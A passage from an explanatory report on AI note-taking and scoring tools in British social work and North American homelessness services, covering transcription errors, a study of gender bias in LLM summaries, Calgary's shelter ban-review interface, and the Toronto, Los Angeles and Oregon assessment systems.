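The software then turns speech into text. Coram (2025), a children's charity, reported over 96 percent transcript accuracy in a pilot of Magic Notes, against a target of 85 percent. If that means 96 words in every 100, a conversation of 5,000 words could contain 200 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but one wrong word could change "he did hit me" to "he didn't hit me". Bruff also notes that transcription can be worse for people with some accents or speech impediments, so error rates for some clients may be much higher than the average.

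Next, a language model fits the transcript to a template. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that the template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the one for formal supervision removes them. Removing them makes sense for a meeting between colleagues, but if Jamie mentions that he has given up football because his stepfather drives him there, a model could drop the remark as small talk.

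Ruth can put the remark back when she edits the draft, if she notices that it is missing. A false statement would be visible on the page, but to find an omission she has to remember what Jamie said or go back to the transcript.

Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete the transcripts within 90 days. This protects families' privacy, but if a court relies on the note a year later, nobody can check it against the transcript of what Jamie said, and the judge may not know that a model drafted the note.

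### Thirty-nine interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Bruff works, has produced the fullest account of how British social workers use these tools. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used transcription tools. The fieldwork covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an English advice organisation.

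Most interviewees said that the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Even enthusiasts had seen errors. One social worker found a draft that described a client's suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed the description before filing the record. Other drafts had the wrong names, or focused on pets and the weather when the important subject was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One interviewee called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

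Councils made social workers responsible for catching these errors but rarely agreed on how they should do it. Some interviewees skimmed a draft for two minutes, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. This checking can easily add to the unrecorded work that data systems depend on.

No interviewee reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some thought they had seen them in colleagues' records. People can't report mistakes they failed to notice, so the reports about colleagues are more informative. They still don't show how common the errors are, because the sample was small. Bruff says councils' evaluations tend to measure efficiency rather than the quality of the records.

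### The same record for a man and a woman

A social worker can check a draft against their memory of a visit, but a manager reading a summary of an old file may have no memory of the case. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries change when only the person's gender is changed.

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London borough had written between 2010 and 2020. A language model produced a second version of each in which only the gender differed, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and two older ones for comparison, T5 and BART, both from 2019.

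Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender. T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the most:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| All physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| All mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to describe the document instead of the woman, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs." In one pair, the man's summary recorded that he had gone to hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications".

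The average gap was small. Gemma used about 4.1 physical-health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. But a gap this small can occur when many pairs of summaries show no difference and a few leave out a woman's diagnosis.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented any of 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in almost 1.6 million checks. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from leaving things out. A worker who read only Mrs Smith's summary would find nothing false in it, and could discover what was left out only by reading the original or the model's summary for an otherwise identical man.

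Rickman argues that managers who read such summaries might give women less care, but did not test this. The records were also only 200 to 500 words long, whereas the appeal of these tools is that they can summarise files covering decades.

The models are now old. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* adds that it is unclear which models councils use. The results are therefore a poor guide to the tools social workers use in late 2026. But they show that two models released in the same year can differ greatly in how they treat women, so a council can't assume that a recent model is fair. Parker says that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare in accuracy or bias.

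### Time saved and time spent checking

Social workers have good reason to want less paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families.

Several organisations have reported large savings from Magic Notes, including Coram, Dumfries and Galloway, and the councils described in Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* and the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*.

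| Organisation | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Somerset | About 11 hours a week for each practitioner, in a trial with 20 staff |
| Dumfries and Galloway | Up to 9 hours a week on average, in an adult protection team |
| Coram | Notes and assessments completed 50–60% faster |
| Kingston | About 75% less note-taking in supervision meetings |

These figures may not apply to everyone, because they come from organisations that had chosen to try the tool and some are based on staff's own estimates. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff but has about 300 regular users, who are probably the people the tool helps most.

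The savings also depend on how carefully staff check the drafts. Suppose Ruth would need an hour to write up an hour-long visit herself. If she skims the draft for two minutes, she saves 58 minutes. If she also reads the whole transcript to look for omissions, she saves only about 20 minutes, because an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, which would take her almost 40 minutes to read at a normal speed. If a pilot's results include the hours saved but not how staff checked their drafts, the savings could be due to careless checking.

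The most prominent estimate from 2026 concerns probation, a neighbouring service. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports an estimate that Justice Transcribe, a government transcription tool, could save 450,000 staff hours a year. In October, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented the tool as a practical example for other public bodies. The figure is a projection and doesn't measure how accurate the notes are or whether anyone on probation is better off.

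Employers differ in how they use the time these tools save. One council in the Ada Lovelace study bought a tool to reduce its backlog. Its social workers saw more people but still worked long hours, and their contact with each person was no better. Another council wanted to improve staff's work-life balance, and its social workers were delighted to finish at five. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan refused to treat the tool as a way to cut costs or give social workers more cases.

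### Attention to the client

The case for the tools rests on more than saving time. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they felt more present when they weren't taking notes or looking at a laptop. Morgan said some staff thought pausing to write had taken up 30 to 40 percent of the time in complex meetings. One social worker used her spare time to message children about things like their day at school, beyond the contact the law required.

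The records may also improve. A transcript preserves a child's exact words, which may matter to an adult who grew up in care and later asks for their file. Morgan recalled writing very detailed notes as a new social worker, then shorter ones as time ran short. Councils should therefore compare the AI draft with the note a tired worker would write on a Friday evening, which could be worse. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool may do as well as an overstretched social worker, or better.

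It is less clear that clients feel they get more attention. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the webinar about an experiment in which English carers read about a fictional needs assessment. He and his colleagues randomly varied whether the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of checking. Ratings were lower on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a check. Participants rated the process with a checked AI summary as more transparent than the one with handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for being treated as a person rather than a case. They were reacting to a written scenario, so a real social worker who looks up and listens might get better ratings.

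### Guidance from professional bodies

Official guidance mostly tells social workers to stay in charge, with less detail on how to do so. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* tells staff that no statutory guidance exists on the subject, but that their usual professional standards still apply. Social Work England has said it will consider the recommendations of research it commissioned, including updating those standards where necessary. Among surveyed social workers who had graduated in the past five years, 86 percent had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

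Employers have set their own rules on AI. Some encourage staff to use it on home visits, while others forbid it in face-to-face work. Some police forces have banned transcription tools from joint meetings with social workers and children because of concerns about accuracy, so a social worker may have to follow different rules on the same day.

The government has begun to collect advice from people who use the tools. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes meetings that the Department for Education commissioned, held between June and October 2026 with hundreds of practitioners, managers and data staff. Participants agreed that professional judgement must remain central and that councils need to rethink how they check the quality of records. The organisers have since developed a training framework with five suggested sessions.

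### Writing as part of judgement

Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, point out that writing is part of how social workers assess a case and form a professional judgement, although employers often treat it as an administrative burden. If writing does play this role, it is harder to keep judgement central when AI writes the notes.

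Ruth, for example, might begin her own note with "Jamie seems settled at home", then remember how quiet he became and realise she doesn't believe what she wrote. She would then ring his school before finishing the note. If an AI draft says "Jamie's mother reports that he is settled", Ruth can confirm that his mother said this and file the note without asking herself whether his mother was right.

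This is a plausible account of how people think, but there is little evidence on whether the tools weaken social workers' judgement. The Ada Lovelace interviews can't show whether they do, because someone who skipped a useful thought wouldn't know to mention it. The pilots reported mainly on time and satisfaction. Evidence that the tools improve decisions is also missing, and according to CASCAIDr, nobody has established a robust causal link between transcription tools and better outcomes for clients.

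Much of the writing probably takes little thought, such as typing Jamie's address into a third form. In the survey cited by Research in Practice, 32 percent of social workers spent no time on reflective practice (time set aside to think about their work), and another 42 percent spent less than an hour a week. If the tools freed time for reflection, judgement could improve. But writing the note may be the only time these workers think a case through, so they would have the most to lose if the saved time went to another visit.

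Some ways of using the tools leave more of the thinking to social workers. In Coram's pilot, social workers often rewrote drafts in their own style and added details. Some interviewees in the Ada Lovelace study dictated their notes in the car after a visit, usually because the client didn't want to be recorded. If Ruth dictated her notes like this, she would lose Jamie's exact words, but she would have to decide for herself what had happened in the room, and she could mention his silence.

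## Tools and procedures that leave interpretation to staff

Software can help staff read a client's records without scoring the client. An agency that keeps using a score can change who writes the questions, when staff see the result, or what happens when they disagree with it. These changes are meant to keep context in the decision or leave staff in control of it, but they usually take more time, make decisions less consistent, or both.

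### Reviewing bans at a Calgary shelter

The Calgary Drop-In Centre is the largest emergency shelter in Calgary, Canada, and about 500 people sleep there on an average night. Staff can ban a client who endangers others, but in winter a ban can put the client in danger too. A category 1 ban, given for something like using drugs in the building, may last only 24 hours, while a category 4 ban, given for something like hurting someone with a weapon, can last months.

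A committee of staff from the shelter, security, health and housing teams meets every Thursday to review the past week's category 3 and 4 bans. They can keep a ban, change its length or category, lift it, or replace it with a condition, such as speaking to a supervisor before coming back in. They try to reach agreement, and vote if they can't.

In *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) describe working with 16 staff over 18 months to design an interface for this committee. They interviewed staff, ran three design sessions and watched five committee meetings. The committee had been using the shelter's general database, which spread a client's details over 23 pages of similar-looking tables. When the person at the keyboard scrolled or changed page, other members sometimes lost track of which client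 they were discussing.

The new interface has two pages. One lists the clients banned in the past week, usually 20 to 40 people. The other shows one client's records, including their photo, age, housing status, past and present bans, and all the logs staff have written about them. A chart shows when the client checked in to the shelter, with their bans marked on it. The interface gives no score and recommends no decision.

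The researchers had expected staff to want software that condensed the logs, some of which run to several paragraphs. Staff mostly resisted this, even simple forms such as a count of bans or a summary by keyword. *The Human Behind the Data* (Masrani, He and Messier, 2023), which covers the first five months, reports that the group sketched a "Quick Summary" and a "Deep-Dive" into a client's records, and preferred the "Deep-Dive" for the committee.

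All seven staff who gave closing interviews liked the result. One said the chart made it obvious when a client with no earlier bans had received a very severe one. Before, this staff member would have assumed that the ban was justified.

### Why staff wanted the raw notes

Staff distrusted summaries because they knew how their colleagues wrote the records. One worker might call a client "belligerent" without describing what he did. Another wrote that an unhappy client had spat at them, and a committee member wanted to know whether the spit had landed. In a third case, a ban was labelled "Harm to Staff", although the log described only an attempt. A count of violent incidents would probably have included that case, but a committee that reads the log can question the label.

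The records were also incomplete. Staff wrote more readily about trouble, which required them to act, than about a client's strengths. They had no good way to record relationships between clients. In one incident, a woman gave a man a knife and he stabbed another client. An interviewee wanted to know what control she had over him, whether she belonged to a gang, and what might have happened to him if he had refused. The interviewee could not learn any of this from the database.

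Other entries left out what it is like to live in a shelter. Staff sometimes banned people for "failure to de-escalate". One interviewee thought that a client who shouted but hit nobody might be reacting normally to a stressful place, and had arguably handled it well.

Four of the seven interviewees felt that relying on data could conflict with the values of their work. A client with many bans can get a reputation as dangerous, and staff may stop seeing the rest of the person. One interviewee compared the data to a canvas that the committee then paints on.

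These are better reasons for holding a discussion than for displaying every note. A vague log is still vague when the committee reads all of it, and an interface can't display a kindness that nobody wrote down. The raw notes let members notice that information is missing, but someone who knows the client then has to supply it, or someone has to go and ask.

### The data-outsourcing continuum

Staff were happy to let software do more in other decisions. Masrani and colleagues place these decisions on a "data-outsourcing continuum", which runs from reluctance to willingness to hand a decision to a data system. They describe three levels:

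| Staff attitude | What the software should do | Example from the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | Display the records and leave staff to interpret them | Reviewing a serious ban |
| In between | Flag unusual patterns for staff to look into | A client listed as housed who still checks in two or three times a day |
| Willing | Make the decision | Sending new clients to one support programme and long-term shelter users to another |

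A flag is useful mainly because it gives a worker something to ask about. A housed client who keeps coming back may need food or have trouble with a roommate. One worker who was interviewed noticed that a client disappeared in the first week of every month. The client turned out to be spending an entire disability payment on a hotel, so the worker could ask whether the client would rather pay rent.

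The example of a fully automated decision was a tool that an interviewee imagined. It would send new clients to staff who try to get them housed quickly, and long-term users with a certain number of bans or drug poisonings to case management. It would decide who got which kind of support, but not who got an apartment.

Masrani and colleagues suggest that staff are more willing to automate a decision when the data need little interpretation and less is at stake. A check-in, for example, needs less interpretation than a log about a fight. But the imagined tool would also count bans, which staff knew to be inconsistent. The shelter's existing vulnerability score also counted bans, and a worker responsible for housing triage sometimes ignored the score and read the logs instead, as Masrani and colleagues reported in 2023. Staff may have accepted bans in the imagined tool because an unfair ban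 there would bring a client more support rather than less.

The continuum is therefore a good way to start a conversation about a new tool, but a decision is not necessarily safe to automate just because staff are willing to automate it. Security staff on the committee were also more willing to follow a fixed procedure than housing staff, so a designer who consulted only one team could place a decision at a different level than a designer who consulted the other.

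### Costs and limits of the Calgary design

A committee takes a lot of staff time. Seven people attended one of the early meetings that the researchers watched. If a meeting of that size covers 20 to 40 clients in two hours, each client gets three to six minutes of discussion, which is not long for a complicated family. Each client also takes 21 to 42 minutes of staff time. At that rate, a child-abuse hotline with 10,000 reports a year would need 3,500 to 7,000 staff hours, or roughly two to four full-time workers, which a large county might well be able to fund.

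Consistency is harder to secure. Eleven of the participating staff came to at least one of the five observed meetings, but only two came to all five, partly because the committee's membership changed during the study. Two clients banned for the same behaviour could still face people with different views about bans.

The study can't show whether the committee made better decisions. Masrani and colleagues did not compare decisions made with the old and new interfaces, or measure what happened to clients, such as how many were hurt inside the shelter or spent cold nights outside it. Only seven people gave closing interviews, all at one shelter, and the interviewers belonged to the team that had designed the tool. Use of the interface declined slightly as new members joined.

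### Prejudice in raw records

A critic could say that this design removes the main protection a score offers, which is that it applies one rule to everybody. A committee that reads hundreds of old notes can find support for almost any decision, including one its members reached because they dislike the client.

However, replacing the notes with a score would not remove the prejudice in them. A manager in Calgary said that some staff might be banning clients far more often than others. A score based on the number of bans gives a ban from a worker who can't bear shouting the same weight as any other. A committee with the logs can see who placed the ban and why. One interviewee said that seven logs about one client from the same worker would be a reason to look into what was going on between the worker and the client. Committee members from different teams can also challenge one another.

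Having a committee read notes from several workers works best against the prejudice of one worker. If many staff are quick to see young Indigenous men as threatening, the file of one such client might contain warnings from six workers, and the committee could mistake these for independent pieces of evidence. Reading more notes would then make the problem worse.

Discussion can also favour clients whom somebody on the committee likes. One interviewee found that personal stories about a client made decisions more compassionate, but nobody can tell such stories about a quiet client whom no one on the committee knows. Toronto hides much of a client's history from shelter workers, partly because staff who read it might turn the person away, whereas Calgary shows this kind of history to its committee.

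Scores are also easier to audit. Because the VI-SPDAT calculated everyone's score in the same way, researchers in Los Angeles could measure how often it missed vulnerable Black clients. A committee produces no such score, but a shelter could still check whether the committee lifts bans equally often for clients of different races after similar incidents. The shelter could also give two groups the same logs, remove the client's name, photo and race from one group's copies, and compare the groups' decisions.

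Masrani and colleagues report no check of this kind, so the objection is partly right. Raw records help staff question a colleague's unfair entry, but nobody has shown that they made the committee's decisions fairer overall. Decisions based on raw records are not necessarily less fair than decisions based on a score, since Allegheny's workers produced a smaller racial gap than their tool would have produced alone.

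### Toronto's needs assessment

Toronto does not rank people by predicted risk when deciding who gets supportive housing. After a pilot with 14 shelters and seven street outreach providers, the city launched its assessment, STARS (Service Triage, Assessment and Referral Support), at all agencies on its shelter database in June 2022, according to CAEH's *How Toronto's Shelter System Flow Data is Driving Change*.

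*Toronto's STARS Tools and Processes* (CAEH, 2022), the slides from a webinar by city officials, explains the design of STARS. A worker first records basic information and marks the person's need for support as low, moderate or high. The next part tracks the documents the person needs for housing, such as identification and proof of income. People the city has prioritised for supportive housing then get a longer assessment of the help they want. None of these parts produces a numerical score.

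The longer assessment records the order of events and the reasons for them. In the city's sample form, a woman called JT lost a shared apartment after child protection became involved because of her boyfriend's violence. The couple stayed with friends and relatives until she left him and went to a shelter for abused women. Four months later she went back to him and moved into a camp. When the weather turned cold, she left for a youth shelter while he stayed behind. A VI-SPDAT total could include points for her homelessness and the relationship, but it could not show that she had left him and returned, which a worker looking for a safe apartment for her would want to know.

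The worker then goes through nine kinds of support with the client, asks who already helps them and what matters most to them, and finishes by asking how and how often they would like follow-up support. According to the slides, workers should be conversational and needn't read the questions exactly as written.

Toronto still has to choose who gets housing. In 2021 it matched 1,055 people to supportive housing, about 5 percent of everyone using its homelessness services. The city now ranks people under a separate policy instead of in the needs assessment. Moon and colleagues list chronically homeless people, Indigenous people and seniors among the groups that federal rules direct communities to consider.

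Separating the two gives both client and worker less reason to exaggerate, because a client who already has priority doesn't have to seem as ill as possible to keep a place in the queue. But a very sick person who doesn't fit the priority rules may never reach the longer assessment.

The design mainly addresses lost context, because workers update the record as they get to know the client. This takes time that some shelters don't have. Moon and colleagues found that shelters with more staff could do more to build trust. They also found that some workers explained why they had marked a client as high-need, while others left that to the housing worker. Clients with similar needs can therefore end up with very different records. The answers also depend on what clients say about themselves, so someone who doesn't recognise their own illness may still appear well for months.

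Workers strongly supported the approach, which the city had developed with Indigenous organisations, frontline staff and people who had been homeless. Moon and colleagues did not measure whether the approach led to fairer or more lasting housing.

### Rebuilding the Los Angeles questionnaire

Los Angeles kept a score but asked caseworkers and people who had been homeless to help rebuild it. The old tool, the VI-SPDAT, had become publicly controversial. In 2021, 39 percent of white adults and 33 percent of Black adults were in its highest-vulnerability group, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). The city's homelessness authority planned to drop the tool but had no replacement at the time. Local lawmakers later voted unanimously for legislation calling for a fairer system, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

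The USC Center for AI in Society team worked with a 20-member advisory board for much of its three-year project. Almost three-quarters of the board had been homeless, and more than half worked in homelessness services. The statistical analysis left nine questions. Community members thought this was too few and asked for others they considered important, which brought the total to 19 with little effect on accuracy. The board also rewrote most of the questions, voted on different wordings and tried them out in role plays.

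Some of the most important changes concern how workers ask the questions. Under the new instructions, workers should not do the assessment at a first meeting, should find a private place if possible, and should offer a break after difficult questions. A client can also ask for a different interviewer. To keep some consistency, workers should read the questions word for word until they are experienced enough to make small changes.

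A case in Stern (2024), *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing*, suggests how much this can matter. Debra Gatlin, a board member who works for the county's mental health department, met a man who had scored 6 on the old questionnaire. After she reassured him that his answers would not get him into trouble, he told her things he had never disclosed, and his score rose to 16 out of 17. This is only one case, and it also shows how much a client's chance of housing can depend on who asks the questions.

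The board could change how the county measured vulnerability, but not whether the most vulnerable people came first. Reba Stevens, who had been homeless for 21 years, argued for helping people who had just lost their homes, before their lives got worse. The other members sympathised but concluded that federal rules required them to put people with the most severe needs first.

The gain in accuracy was small, with the AUC rising from 0.54 to 0.60 (0.5 is guessing). A model the researchers built from about 100 facts, including people's earlier contact with county health services and the justice system, reached 0.83. Part of that advantage probably came from using past contact with county services to predict future contact with them. Still, the county is using a much less accurate score than its records might allow, but caseworkers can ask the questions anywhere and see how many points each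 answer is worth.

Even the figure of 0.60 may not apply to the questionnaire workers now use. The researchers calculated it by reweighting answers to the old questions, and the board then changed the wording. A pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients could have tested the new version, but the team did not keep the clients' answers and measured satisfaction instead. Almost all the clients felt comfortable with the process, and 55 percent of those who remembered the VI-SPDAT thought the new version was better. The clients already knew their case managers and received $60 each, so people assessed on the street by a stranger might be less comfortable.

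The assessment took about 20 minutes, and case managers in the pilot had two hours of training. By April 2026 the county was offering day-long training on the finished tool, according to Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. Under separate guidance, described in a City of Torrance document, workers should request information only when they need it for the next step towards housing.

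The researchers wanted the score to help decide who should get housing first, not which type of housing each person should get. They recommended against setting a minimum score for eligibility, and told the county to use other information when matching people to housing. A colleague had built an algorithm to do the matching, but officials decided not to use it yet, so caseworkers kept their discretion over that step, as Stern reported in December 2024. The county's training notice describes the score a little more loosely, as something that can help connect a person with "the right type of housing". Many communities misused the VI-SPDAT by relying on it to choose the type of housing.

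The rebuild addresses lost context and loss of control, since caseworkers helped write the questions and still choose the housing. It is still unknown whether the rebuild has changed who gets housed or how they fare afterwards.

### Smaller changes to procedure

An agency that can't spend three years rebuilding a questionnaire can still change how staff use the score they have:

| Change | Loss it addresses | Cost in time | Effect on consistency |
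|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score only after staff have discussed the case | Staff may stop forming their own view | Low, if staff already discuss each case | Uncertain, because teams may find different reasons to dismiss the same score |
| Decide in a group | One worker may miss a fact or act on a prejudice | High | Better if the members stay the same, worse if they change every week |
| List what the model cannot see | Staff may not know which facts to add | Low once software produces the list | Probably better, because everyone starts with the same information |
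| Record reasons for overrides | Designers never hear what staff know | A few minutes for each override | Better if someone reads the reasons and acts on them |

The later Colorado trial, in which teams saw the score before they deliberated, measured injuries to children. It did not separate the effects of timing, group discussion and telling staff what the score left out. How much each of these changes protects clients is therefore unknown.

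A list of missing information would be most useful if it were specific to the case, because staff would probably soon stop reading a general warning that appeared on every screen. Beside a score of 6, for example, the software could show a hotline screener that the score excludes today's allegation and the parents' criminal records. It could also show that the software found no record for the stepfather because the caller didn't know his date of birth. The screener would then know to ask about him.

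A list of what the score leaves out should also cover what it includes. Teams in Douglas County wrongly assumed that the score counted criminal records, and they looked for gaps mainly when they disliked the result. A list of gaps alone would give them more reasons to dismiss any score they don't like.

Workers who override a score could choose from a few reasons: a fact is missing, a record is wrong, circumstances have changed, or the score gives something too much or too little weight. They could optionally add a sentence of explanation. If workers cite the same missing fact in 40 out of 200 overrides, the agency has good reason to consider adding it to the model or writing a rule for it. If they cite wrong records that often, the agency should check the database.

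The agency could also ask staff for their reasons in a random sample of cases where they followed the score, so that agreeing with it isn't always the easier choice. Staff need replies to their feedback, since Allegheny's screeners lost interest in giving it after often hearing nothing back.

Explaining the reasons for a decision can help colleagues too. One Calgary worker took it "very personally" when the committee changed a ban the worker had placed, but understood the decision after a committee member showed them the records behind it.

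### Oregon's decision to drop its score

An agency may decide that no change to procedure is enough and stop using a tool. Oregon's child-welfare hotline had used a predictive model since 2018. The model, partly inspired by Allegheny's, estimated the chance that a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another investigation. In May 2022, the state's Department of Human Services told staff that they would stop using the model at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families the department investigated.

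Oregon moved to Structured Decision Making, whose tools guide workers through set questions about a case. Workers have to answer questions about what the caller described, which can bring the current allegation back into the decision. The reasons for a recommendation are also easier to follow than those behind a score calculated from hundreds of records. But a worker following set questions does not necessarily have more freedom than one with an advisory score. In one of the two states that Bosk and Feely studied, workers felt so constrained by a tool from the same family that some changed their answers.

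Answering structured questions can also take longer than reading a score, and the questions may leave out family history that a model could summarise in seconds. They should make screening more consistent than unaided judgement, provided workers interpret them in the same way.

The department did not say publicly which disparities had influenced its decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had caused them or whether the new procedure was likely to reduce them. An agency that replaces a score could keep calculating it for a year without showing it to anyone. It could then compare the families that staff investigated with those the score would have flagged, and use hospital records to see which children later came to harm.
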